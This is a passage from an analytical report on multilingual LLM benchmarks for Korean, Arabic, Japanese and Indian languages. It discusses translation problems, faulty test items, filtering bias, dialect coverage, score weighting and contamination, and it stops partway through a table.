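LAMBADA is the clearest example of why literal translation was not enough. The English test removes the last word of a passage, usually a noun, and asks the model to supply it from the context. Korean sentences normally end in a verb, so removing the last word would usually test the model on a verb instead. SNU made a new test from out-of-copyright Korean literature and removed an important noun from the middle of a sentence.

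서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, reported the results. Foreign models came first in all seven areas:

| Area | Best foreign model | Best Korean model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7, 99.12 | Kanana 2, 95.41 | 3.71 |
| Instruction following | Gemma 4 31B, 85.02 | Kanana 2, 76.58 | 8.44 |
| Harder science | GPT-5.5, 97.77 | Kanana 2, 88.52 | 9.25 |
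| Literary context | Claude Opus 4.7, 98.76 | Mi:dm 2.0 Base, 86.65 | 12.11 |
| Maths | GPT-5.5, 96.29 | A.X 4.0 Light, 82.18 | 14.11 |
| Emotion in dialogue | Claude Opus 4.7, 79.23 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 61.06 | 18.17 |
| Commonsense | Claude Opus 4.7, 93.37 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 69.77 | 23.60 |

The gap in basic science looks small mainly because the test is easy. Kakao's Kanana 2 got 4.59% of the questions wrong and Claude 0.88%, so the Korean model made about five times as many mistakes. The commonsense test has two options per question, so guessing earns 50%. EXAONE scored 40% of the way from 50% to a perfect score, and Claude 87%.

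Foreign models also won by 12 points on the literary test, which SNU built in Korean from the start. So translated questions can't be the whole reason for their lead.

The results don't show how good South Korea's best models are, however. SNU tested SK Telecom's A.X 4.0, KT's Mi:dm 2.0, LG's EXAONE 4.0, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Kakao's Kanana 2. In the 2026 national contest, LG and SK Telecom used newer models. LG used the K-EXAONE series, which it introduced in *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), and SK Telecom used the model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). SNU's results don't include Upstage, the third team remaining in the contest. Some of the Korean models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, although Google's Gemma 4, which is about the same size as EXAONE 4.0, came first in the instruction-following test.

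Newer Korean models still trail the latest models from OpenAI and Google on at least one untranslated test, South Korea's college entrance exam. 이 (2026) reported in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* that both companies' models got all 450 points, while LG's K-EXAONE 2.5, the best Korean model, finished more than 35 points behind.

Korean developers get better results on tests they have picked themselves. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that KT's model beat all the others compared on every benchmark of Korean society, culture and specialised knowledge, including KT's own. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that Upstage's model had the highest average of those compared on nine Korean tests, three of which Upstage built itself. SK Telecom argues that tests designed around English may miss differences in how well models handle Korean. Its model,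 A.X K2, came first by 1.05 points on the company's own commonsense test, but with 496 questions a lead that small could easily be chance. These developers may be right that translated tests undervalue their models, but they have an interest in saying so.

### When translation makes sense

The argument for translating tests is strongest in maths and science, and the evidence mostly supports it. Only 2% of the science, technology and maths questions in Singh and colleagues' sample depended on culture. ARC had the best translations in EU20, and scores on ARC and MGSM agreed well with human votes. Programming tests may be even safer to translate because the code can stay the same. Alzubaidi and colleagues describe Arabic versions of two such tests that translate only the instructions and comments.

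However, the high correlations may arise because models that are good at maths tend to be good at most things, so they don't show that a maths test measures ability in Arabic or Korean. Some of these tests are also now nearly useless for ranking top models, since a score of 99.12% leaves almost no room for improvement.

Translation can save less money than expected. Machine translation is cheap, but somebody has to check it, and the professionals in Singh and colleagues' study changed more than a third of the questions they reviewed. Native tests can also be fairly cheap if a country has suitable exams, which is where the native Arabic MMLU got its 14,575 questions. Translation saves much more for a language with few published exams, where the realistic alternative may be no test.

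The best reason to translate a test set is to compare how well a model performs in different languages. In the puzzle benchmark *NOLLI*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B solved 68.3% of the directly translated puzzles in English and 69.5% in Korean, which suggests that it reasons about as well in Korean as in English. Two unrelated sets of questions could not show this, because one might be harder than the other.

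Scores can be compared across languages only if the translations are equally good, and in EU20 they were not. The typical translation rating was about 0.87 for German, Danish and Swedish but 0.75 for Latvian, so a low Latvian score may partly reflect poor translation. Localisation also makes comparison harder, because each change that makes a question more natural in Korean makes it less like the English one. This is usually acceptable for a national leaderboard, which compares models within one language and doesn't need questions that match the English versions.

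Direct translation also leaves out skills that exist only in the target language. NOLLI includes Korean puzzles that require a model to work with the parts of a syllable. Mid-sized models such as Gemma 4 31B did reliably well on the directly translated puzzles but scored much lower on the syllable puzzles.

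## Test sets written in the language

An operator can avoid translation problems by using a native test set, one originally written in the language being tested. Native questions tend to read better. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presented a Korean counterpart to MMLU made entirely from Korean exams. Two of the researchers found 98.4% of a sample of its questions naturally phrased, compared with 86.1% for a machine-translated MMLU. About a fifth of the KMMLU questions required knowledge of Korea, while none of the translated ones did. The two were rating their own test, but the result is plausible. However, native test sets have their own faults and may test something much narrower than ability in the language.

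### Where the questions come from

Most native questions come from exams, because most countries already have thousands of exam questions. School exams measure knowledge of the national curriculum. ArabicMMLU, the native counterpart to MMLU on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, draws on school exams from eight Arab countries. Aptitude tests, such as Saudi Arabia's, measure verbal and mathematical reasoning and require less local knowledge.

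Professional and civil-service exams mostly test technical knowledge and national rules. *JBE-QA* (2025) splits ten years of Japanese bar exams into 3,464 true-or-false statements. Todo and Ishikawa's *ShigyoBench* contains 8,979 questions from eight Japanese licensing exams, including those for patent attorneys and accountants.

The alternative is to pay people to write new questions. These can cover subjects that no exam does, such as festivals and table manners, but they are slow to write. For *JamC-QA* (Oka, Shibata and Yoshida, 2025), 11 people wrote questions about Japan at 7 to 10 a day each, so the first 1,596 questions took roughly 190 person-days. Reusing exams takes somewhat less work per question. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turned official Korean licensing exams into a test of 2,822 questions for about $14,000. Its 23 annotators needed eight working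 days, or at most 184 person-days, mainly to correct text that a program had extracted from PDFs.

### QIMMA's check of Arabic benchmarks

TII, the developer of Falcon, checked the questions in the 14 benchmarks it planned to use for QIMMA, its newer Arabic leaderboard, before ranking any models. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* describes how two Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, marked every question and its answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, including whether the text was readable, the question could be answered and the answer key was right.

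According to Hugging Face's *QIMMA*, TII dropped a question immediately if both models scored it below 7 out of 10, and native Arabic speakers decided if only one did. The paper instead describes human review of every flagged question, including those flagged because the models strongly disagreed.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Discarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU (school exams) | 14,163 | 436 | 3.1% |
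| MizanQA (Moroccan law) | 1,769 | 41 | 2.3% |
| PalmX (Islamic and general culture) | 3,001 | 25 | 0.8% |
| MedAraBench (medicine) | 4,960 | 33 | 0.7% |
| FannOrFlop (poetry) | 6,984 | 43 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | 21,358 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Total | 52,235 | 588 | 1.1% |

Some questions had an answer key that was wrong, was empty or pointed to an option that didn't exist. Others had garbled text or referred to a missing table. A few ArabCulture questions treated a stereotype about a whole nation or gender as the correct answer. In FannOrFlop, which asks for explanations of poems, some reference answers broke the format that the test requires of models.

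The faults were concentrated in a few places. Some ArabicMMLU subjects lost more than 80% of their questions, which TII attributes to how the source material was processed. Any leaderboard that averages subject scores gives a subject made up mostly of broken questions as much weight as a sound one.

The true share of faulty questions is probably higher than 1.1%. A question with a wrong answer key but no other fault fails only one or two of the ten criteria, so it can score 8 or 9 and pass. The models also can't detect a wrong key on a question they can't answer correctly.

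TII published scores only for the cleaned tests, so there is no earlier ranking for comparison. But the deletions can't have had a large effect. QIMMA's overall score is the mean of 14 benchmark scores. Even if one model had got every discarded question right and another had got them all wrong, restoring the questions would change the gap between them by only about 0.6 points. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B led by 1.9 points, so the deletions did not decide first place. They could have decided the order of Jais-2-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which were 0.06 points apart.

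QIMMA's choice of tests matters far more. Two of the 14 are Arabic versions of English programming tests, the only translated part of the leaderboard. TII rewrote the Arabic in 453 of the 542 problems in these two tests, which may have affected scores more than the deletions did. Without the two tests, Jais-2-70B would come first with an average of 71.5, and Qwen3.5-397B would fall to fifth with 67.4.

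The scoring method still affects results when the questions are clean and written in the language. A version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that checked the questions, got only 37.2% on the cleaned ArabicMMLU, while the much smaller Jais-2-8B got 74.0%. That score probably understates Qwen3-235B's ability. QIMMA scores multiple-choice questions from the probabilities a model assigns to the options, without letting it reason first, and this seems to disadvantage some models.

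### KMMLU and its successors

Faults can easily survive a review, as they did in KMMLU. Son and colleagues collected 371,002 questions from 533 sources, including licensing exams, a civil-service test and the college entrance exam. They removed duplicates and errors, then chose 35,030 of the questions that people found hardest for the test set. After a six-month public trial, they corrected 741 questions. They also checked the whole test by hand for copyright problems and noticed no further errors.

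Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at LG AI Research, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for faults, and used a simple text search to find questions that gave away their own answer. Together these flagged 7.66% of the test:

| Fault | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or ungrammatical wording | 1,284 | 3.7% |
| Wrong mathematical or chemical notation | 846 | 2.4% |
| Missing table, figure or other information | 512 | 1.5% |
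| Answer given away in the question | 42 | 0.1% |

This doesn't mean Korean exams are worse than Arabic ones. Hong and colleagues counted small slips such as "m2" for "m²", which would usually pass under TII's criteria, but they didn't check whether the answer keys were right. They also found that 5.36% of the test questions duplicated others in the test, which gives some facts extra weight.

KMMLU-Redux, the corrected version of KMMLU, has 2,587 questions from 100 technical qualification exams, all of which require a degree or long work experience. The team first removed questions that at least four of seven small models could answer, then checked the rest by hand.

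The ranking hardly changed between the two versions of KMMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.995. If the comparison covered 30 models, that correlation would still allow about 11 swaps between neighbours, so it doesn't settle which model comes first. But KMMLU's faults evidently didn't mix up strong and weak models, even though they made individual scores less accurate.

KMMLU-Pro is a separate test based on exams for 14 professions, including law, pharmacy and accounting. The questions and answers come from government files, which makes wrong answers in the key unlikely, and LG plans to replace them each year. LG's own model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 67.7%, behind open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek.

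### Recall of local facts

Many exam questions test knowledge of a particular fact. KMMLU includes questions on the main cause of a gas explosion in the city of Daegu and the minimum distance between an apartment building and a road. A model can understand the Korean perfectly and still be unable to work out the answers.

An experiment with KMMLU-Pro supports this. Hong and colleagues let Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write more reasoning before answering. Their scores rose overall, but barely rose on the exams for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents, and herbal pharmacists. Reasoning improved many models' scores on the accountancy exam, presumably because that exam involves calculation.

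A Korean user may well need to know a local building rule that a model trained mostly on English may not know. Son and colleagues picked out 1,305 KMMLU questions that require knowledge of Korea. GPT-4 led Naver's HyperCLOVA X by 6.6 points on KMMLU as a whole but by only 1.2 points on these questions. A translated test would have missed most of HyperCLOVA X's relative strength on Korean knowledge.

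Exam questions don't cover facts in proportion to how often people need them. Every model failed the same 73 Korea-specific questions, and 31 of those were about a single law on private security companies. A developer could gain up to 2.4 points on the Korea-specific subset by training its model on that law.

Exams also tend to be online, often with answers. KMMLU's questions came from websites where people upload past papers, and Hong and colleagues found traces of 1.88% of the test in a public collection of web text. A model's training data may therefore include some of the questions.

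### IndQA

Having experts write new questions avoids much of this, but how a developer selects those questions can cause another problem. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions on Indian culture and daily life in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Working with OpenAI, 261 experts in India wrote the questions, each with an ideal answer and a list of points that a good answer should make or avoid. A model judge checks each point, and the score is the weighted share of points met.

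To keep the test hard, OpenAI tried every question on its best models at the time: GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only the ones that most of these models failed.

Suppose two equally good models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and each answers half of the questions the other misses. If the developer keeps only the 40 questions the first model missed, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%. IndQA's filter is milder because it required a majority of several models to fail a question, but it also biases scores against the models used for filtering.

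KMMLU-Redux shows how using a model to filter a test can lower that model's score. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, one of the seven models used to filter it, scored 17.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The filter makes three comparisons unreliable:

- **OpenAI's models against others.** OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put all its models at a disadvantage. If an Indian model beat GPT-5 on IndQA, it might simply have different weaknesses.
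- **Older OpenAI models against newer ones.** GPT-4o helped to filter the whole test, while GPT-5 helped with only part of it. Some of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from the selection. This is awkward, because OpenAI mainly wants to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models.
- **One language against another.** The questions differ between languages, so OpenAI warns against using IndQA as a language leaderboard. The filter adds to the problem. If OpenAI's models were better at Hindi than at Odia, it would have removed more of the easy Hindi questions, making the two languages look more alike than they are.

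Comparisons between models from other companies should be more reliable, provided that those models weren't trained on OpenAI's answers and don't share its mistakes. However, an Indian national programme would most like to compare its models with OpenAI's.

### Do Japanese models do better on Japanese questions?

JamC-QA is a more useful test of home advantage. It was developed by SB Intuitions, a Japanese company that also makes the Sarashina models. The company told its question writers not to use Wikipedia or similar sources, so that a model wouldn't gain just from having trained on one website. One question asks which feeling is missing from the faces of a set of traditional festival dolls (the answer is joy).

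SB Intuitions also filtered out easy questions, but with eight small models that weren't in the main comparison. This reduced the test from 1,596 questions to 1,045 and lowered the scores of the eight large models without changing their order:

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2-8x70B | Japanese, from scratch | 68.8% |
| Sarashina2-70B | Japanese, from scratch | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 70B | Llama 3.1 with further training on Japanese | 61.1% |
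| Nemotron-4 340B | Multilingual | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Multilingual | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multilingual | 54.4% |
| llm-jp-3 172B (beta) | Japanese, from scratch | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Multilingual | 42.8% |

Most of the Japanese models do better on this test, relative to foreign ones, than on older tests. On JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test of general common sense, multilingual models scored about as well as Japanese ones. Multilingual models also do well on JMMLU, where 52 of the 56 subjects are translated from MMLU, as Oka, Shibata and Yoshida (2026) note in the final version of their paper. The test in that version has 2,309 questions, and Japanese models again outperform multilingual ones, especially on proverbs, traditional events and local customs.

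The best evidence that training on Japanese text raises scores is Swallow, a Llama model given further training on Japanese text. It scored 18 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B, far more than chance could explain on 1,045 questions, and it was not made by SB Intuitions, the company that wrote the test. Sarashina's first place is weaker evidence because SB Intuitions made that model. Training a model in Japan does not guarantee a high score either, since the LLM-jp consortium's model scored low.

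The 2025 comparison also did not include commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On the Japanese bar exam, Cao, Nishino and colleagues found that commercial reasoning models did best among the 26 models they tested. Japanese training may therefore help most with customs and local knowledge that exams rarely cover.

### Exam scores and usefulness

Todo and Ishikawa call performance on licensing exams a "crucial indicator" of whether models are ready for practical use. Some evidence supports this. Son and colleagues compared benchmark rankings with a ranking based on 3,253 votes by users of a Korean chatbot site. The correlation was 0.94 for KMMLU and 0.86 for a translated MMLU. Native exams seem to be the better guide here, as they were for Chinese.

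A model with a higher average score can pass fewer licensing exams. Most of the exams in KMMLU-Pro require 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. OpenAI's o1 averaged slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 78.1% against 77.7%, but passed 10 of the 14 exams while Claude passed 12. Three other models scored over 85% on the pharmacist exam but failed because they scored too low on Korean law. Such a model might explain drug interactions well and still give a Korean pharmacist bad legal advice.

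Passing KMMLU-Pro is easier than passing the actual licensing exams, because Hong and colleagues left out questions that depend on images and the later stages in which candidates have to write. Lawyers and accountants spend much of their time writing, but KMMLU-Pro scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do that writing in Korean.

QIMMA's results suggest that a model's exam knowledge can be a poor guide to how well it writes. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B got 35.3% on ArabicMMLU and Jais-2-70B got 81.3%, but at explaining Arabic poems they scored 57.5 and 56.1. Qatar's Fanar got 67.4% on ArabicMMLU and 0.02 out of 100 on the poems, probably because its replies didn't follow the required format. The poetry scores measure similarity to a reference answer, which is a crude way to judge an explanation, but they would be hard to predict from the exam scores.

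## Dialects, scripts and languages left out of the score

A native question can still be in a form of the language that people rarely speak. School exams in Arab countries are in Modern Standard Arabic, the written language of schools, newspapers and government. It has no native speakers. People grow up speaking a regional dialect and learn the standard language at school, and some with little schooling never master it, as Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues point out in *AL-QASIDA* (2024). A model can therefore come first on a test of standard Arabic and still handle everyday Arabic badly.

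### What "Arabic" and "Indic" cover

Arabic dialects can differ greatly. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. They also give two short sentences whose standard, Egyptian and Jordanian versions share no words.

Technical writing varies less across dialects. In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) compared the vocabulary of the same exam questions in several dialects. They measured overlap as the number of words two versions share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with standard Arabic was 0.70 for the Saudi version and 0.41 for the Moroccan version.

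Even one dialect per country is a simplification. The translation dataset *Alexandria* (2026) lists three varieties for Saudi Arabia and at least eight for Palestinians, named after towns and villages.

India has 22 official languages, and *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at more than 120 languages and around 19,500 dialects. According to *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), millions of Indians write their languages in Latin letters and mix in English, as in "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). A model that learned Hindi mostly from text in Devanagari may do worse on such text.

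### Which varieties the leaderboards test

The main Arabic leaderboards contain little dialect. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard takes 97 of its 109 tasks from two sets of exam questions in standard Arabic, so at most 11% of its tasks can be in dialect. TII's QIMMA lets visitors filter results by standard Arabic and dialect, but it too has few items known to be in dialect. *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* lists 14 benchmarks for QIMMA. Only one comes from a dialect test suite, and it supplies 180 of the 52,189 items, though some of the others may also contain a little dialect.

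BALSAM, a suite of 78 Arabic tasks, includes several dialects, but Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026) concentrates on formal, professional and institutional Arabic.

MILU uses exam questions in ten Indian languages and English. The Indic LLM Leaderboard uses tests machine-translated into seven languages, according to Analytics India Magazine. AI4Bharat's *indic llm arena* ranks models by users' votes and accepts text that mixes languages, but its operator was still waiting for enough votes to publish an updated ranking.

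| Leaderboard or test | Varieties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2 | Mostly standard Arabic | Dialect at most 11% of tasks |
| QIMMA | Mostly standard Arabic | 0.3% of items from a dialect suite |
| HELM Arabic Enterprise | Formal Arabic | Dialect is not a target |
| BALSAM | Standard Arabic and several dialects | Unclear |
| MILU | Ten Indian languages and English | Hindi 19%, English 17%, others 5–9% each |
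| IndQA | Ten Indian languages, English and Hinglish | About 190 questions per language on average |
| Indic LLM Leaderboard | Seven Indian languages | Same tests translated into each |
| Indic LLM-Arena | Several Indian languages, including mixed text | Depends on what users type |

A test limited to formal Arabic can be a valid way to choose a model for drafting contracts, but a high score on it doesn't mean the model is the best at Arabic overall.

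### Understanding a dialect and replying in it

A model may understand a question in Egyptian Arabic but reply in standard Arabic, even if it can write Egyptian when asked to. AL-QASIDA measures these abilities separately.

To see whether models keep to a user's dialect, Robinson and colleagues wrote between 200 and 400 requests in each of eight national dialects. They took tweets and song lyrics for all eight, added everyday phrases and encyclopedia text for the dialects where these existed, and placed each text inside an instruction that native speakers had translated. To see whether models produce a dialect on demand, they asked for it in English. Two classifiers then scored each reply:

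score = P(reply is in dialect) × P(reply is from the right country)

If the first classifier gives a reply 0.8 and the second gives it 0.5, the reply scores 0.4.

Almost all scores for keeping to the dialect were below 50%. When the team asked in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half the dialects. Most failed replies were in standard Arabic. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic checked a sample and found that the chat models wrote fluently and did what the user asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian.

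SILMA, which topped the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard in October 2024, was the worst of the nine models at keeping to the user's dialect.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same split. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,471 short conversations about daily life, each written in standard Arabic and in the dialect of one of 13 countries. Models had to pick the culturally appropriate reply from three options. In a separate task, they had to continue a conversation in a given dialect, and a classifier checked which dialect they used.

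| Model | Correct choice, standard Arabic | Correct choice, dialect | Replies classified as the requested dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 50.5% |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | 7.8% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| ALLaM-7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 and Gemini understood the dialects about as well as standard Arabic. Hala understood them fairly well but almost never wrote in them. ALLaM wrote in the right dialect far more often than the other two small models, but its multiple-choice answers were only slightly better than guessing. A leaderboard that tests dialect only with multiple-choice questions would rank Hala far above ALLaM, although ALLaM would be better for a user who wants replies in Moroccan Arabic.

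The scores in the last column are probably too low for all the models. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for standard Arabic, the classifier accepted only 72% of its replies as standard Arabic, although GPT-5's translations into standard Arabic were as free of dialect as the human versions. Neighbouring dialects also share many sentences, and Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of one dialect classifier's supposed errors weren't errors.

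Asking a model to name a dialect cannot replace either test. Altakrori and colleagues found that their models answered 48% of questions correctly but named the dialect of those same questions correctly only 18% of the time, barely above the 17% expected from guessing.

### Scores by dialect

DialectalArabicMMLU makes it easier to compare dialects because every version has the same questions. Altakrori and colleagues had native and near-native speakers translate 3,135 English exam questions by hand into five dialects, then tested 19 open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters. They added Jais-2 later and left it out of the average.

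| Model | Standard | Emirati | Egyptian | Saudi | Syrian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 51.9 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Nile-Chat-12B | 63.8 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 62.4 | 60.2 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 55.8 | 52.6 |
| ALLaM-7B | 60.3 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 53.4 |
| NileChat-3B | 55.6 | 53.7 | 54.3 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| Jais-2-70B | 70.7 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 65.0 |

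Falcon-H1-7B beats the much smaller NileChat-3B by 6.8 points in standard Arabic, but the two are level in Moroccan Arabic. A standard Arabic score would therefore be little help to a Moroccan ministry choosing between them. But the top five of the 19 models rank in the same order in standard Arabic and on the average of the five dialects, so adding a dialect test to a leaderboard wouldn't necessarily change which model comes first.

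The test probably understates how much harder everyday dialect is. Its questions cover subjects such as international law and virology, which few people discuss in Moroccan Arabic, and the translators used standard terms where those sounded natural.

AraDiCE, an earlier test suite, covers Egyptian, Levantine and Gulf Arabic. Its developers used machine translation to put existing benchmarks, including the exam questions in ArabicMMLU, into Egyptian and Levantine. People then corrected the translations, according to *Fanar* (2025), the report on Qatar's national model. This produced some 45,000 examples, many more than Altakrori and colleagues got by translating by hand, but the language is somewhat less natural.

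### Indian languages and mixed text

MILU has 79,617 questions, mostly from Indian national and state exams. For some languages Verma and colleagues couldn't find enough, so they had GPT-4o translate questions from the English set.

| Language | Questions | Translated from English | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 27B | Nemotron-4 Mini Hindi 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13,536 | – | 81.8 | 74.8 | 51.4 |
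| Hindi | 14,837 | 1% | 78.6 | 64.3 | 51.4 |
| Marathi | 6,924 | 18% | 73.4 | 59.7 | 39.4 |
| Tamil | 6,372 | 24% | 70.2 | 58.6 | 27.9 |
| Odia | 4,525 | 69% | 70.1 | 44.9 | 26.9 |
| Punjabi | 4,099 | 83% | 73.8 | 59.9 | 26.5 |
| Mean of all 11 | | | 74.7 | 60.5 | 33.0 |

An average score can hide large differences between languages. Nvidia's Nemotron, a small model built for Hindi, averages 33.0, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B averages 32.9. But Nemotron scores 51.4 in Hindi, compared with Llama's 34.6, and scores close to chance in most of the other Indian languages.

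Score gaps here are harder to interpret than in DialectalArabicMMLU because the questions differ between languages. Harder questions alone probably don't explain Gemma's 19-point drop from Hindi to Odia, but they might explain GPT-4o's 8.5-point drop. Most of the Odia and Punjabi questions come from the English set, so they cover less local knowledge than the Hindi questions, and a model could do well in Odia without knowing much about Odisha.

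Indi-RomCoM tests models on text written the way many Indians type. Das and colleagues took 100 items from each of seven tasks and used a program to convert them into Latin-script Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil, with three levels of English mixing, for a total of 8,400 items. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% in English and 61.2% on the versions with the most Indian-language words. India's Sarvam-30B fell from 64.2% to 56.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 61.4% to 54.1%.

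Mixed text lowered the three models' scores but didn't change their ranking. The comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from the Latin script, because the baseline is English rather than Hindi in Devanagari.

Sarvam's model kept to the user's mixed style more often, replying mainly in English 26% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. But the measure is crude and evidently mistakes some mixed replies for English. It classed 99.9% of replies from two models that the team trained on mixed text as mainly English, which the researchers attribute to the Latin letters in the replies. The results also give identical figures for three different models, which is probably an error. Small differences in this study are therefore weak evidence.

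### How the weights decide the winner

Once an operator tests several varieties, it has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose Model A scores 80 in standard Arabic and 50 in dialect, and Model B scores 74 and 62. If w is the share of items in dialect, their overall scores are:

A = 80(1 − w) + 50w = 80 − 30w

B = 74(1 − w) + 62w = 74 − 12w

The two are equal when 6 = 18w, which gives w = 1/3.

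| Share of items in dialect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5 | 73.4 |
| One third | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 68.0 |

Often nobody chooses w deliberately, because it simply follows from the tests that already exist, and most of those are in standard Arabic.

Real models also change rank between standard Arabic and dialect. In the study by Al Kautsar and colleagues, SILMA beats Hala by 0.4 points at choosing replies in standard Arabic but loses by 1.7 in dialect. Hala would lead overall if dialect made up more than about 19% of the items. However, SILMA's lead in standard Arabic is small enough to be due to chance.

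With more than two varieties, an operator can give each the same weight, weight them by number of speakers, or rank models by their worst result. MILU's published average gives every language the same weight. The following table applies the three rules to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, using MILU's ten Indian languages and speaker numbers from India's 2011 census:

| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
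|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Weighted by speakers | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| Worst language | 50.2 (Marathi) | 52.8 (Odia) |

The larger model wins only when the languages are weighted equally, mainly because it scored just 51.0 in Hindi. That is lower than its score in Odia, which suggests a problem with how it was tested. But the weighting rule would have the same effect even if the Hindi score were right.

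Equal weights suit a national programme that has promised to serve every official language. A developer can't make up for poor Odia with slightly better Hindi, as it could if Hindi counted for half the score. But the result then depends on how the operator divides languages into dialects. If the operator counted eight Palestinian varieties separately and Egyptian Arabic once, Palestinian Arabic would have eight times the weight of a dialect with far more speakers.

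Weighting by speakers comes closer to the experience of a typical user, but it lets developers neglect small languages with little effect on the overall score. Odia has about 3.5% of the speakers in this calculation, so a model that scored 20 points lower in Odia would lose only 0.7 points overall. Speaker numbers also depend on judgments about what to count. The census counts Bhojpuri and Rajasthani as Hindi, and a count of native speakers would give standard Arabic a weight of zero, even though government documents are written in it. Weights based on what people type to chatbots would be better, where an operator can get the data.

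Ranking by the worst variety makes most sense for a public service that has to work for everyone. In the invented example, Model B wins 62 to 50. But the lowest of several scores is sensitive to chance. If a model gets 60% right in each of five dialects and each dialect has 200 separate questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The lowest of the five will then be about 4 points below 60 on average, even though the model is equally good at all of them. One badly translated test set can also determine a model's rank.

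### Spelling and annotators

Al Kautsar and colleagues note that most Arabic resources have favoured the standard language because it has fixed spelling and more available data. Dialect spelling varies a lot. In their conversation data, the dialect versions contain slightly fewer words than the standard ones but about 40% more distinct words, a difference they attribute partly to spelling.

This is a weak objection to multiple-choice questions, because users also spell dialect in different ways, so varied spelling makes a test more realistic. The objection is stronger when a program compares a model's writing with a reference text, because it may count a legitimate spelling as a mistake. Al Kautsar and colleagues suspect that such measures make models look worse at translating into dialect than they are. Human graders could avoid this problem, but whether model judges can is a separate question.

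The shortage of annotators is partly real. Altakrori and colleagues had to send the Emirati and Syrian translations back for a second round, and some of the Emirati ones used Saudi words. But Al Kautsar and colleagues started from an existing set of questions and covered 13 dialects with 26 native speakers for about $10,000, less than the $14,000 the LG-led team spent on its Korean licensing exams. In India, Watts, Gumma and colleagues collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models across ten languages for *PARIKSHA*.

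Some dialect tests need almost no new annotators. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reused AL-QASIDA's requests for all eight dialects, omitting only the tweets because of X's rules on redistribution. An operator could do the same now for Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, using classifiers that are imperfect but can detect a model that always replies in standard Arabic.

The objection is much stronger for small languages. Verma and colleagues stopped at 11 languages because they couldn't find enough exam questions in others, and even among those 11 they had to translate most of the Odia, Punjabi, Malayalam and Gujarati sets. Paying people to write new questions would help, but no operator is likely to do that for more than 120 languages.

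## Contamination and training aimed at the test

Well-designed questions in the right dialect can still produce a misleading ranking if developers have trained their models on them. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies or translations of them, in a model's training data. It often happens by accident because developers collect text from much of the public web.

The effect on a score depends on how much of the test has leaked. Suppose a model would normally get a share p of the questions right, but gets a share r of the leaked ones right. If leaked questions make up a share c of the test, its score rises by

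c(r − p)

Hong and colleagues traced 1.88% of KMMLU's questions to web text. If a model that would otherwise get 60% right trained on those questions and remembered all the answers, its score would rise by about 0.75 points (0.0188 × 40). That wouldn't put a weak model in first place, but it could decide the order of two models with close scores at the top.

### From leaked questions to ordinary training

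Training can raise a test score in several ways, and only some of them involve the test's own questions:

| Training material | Example | What a higher score mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
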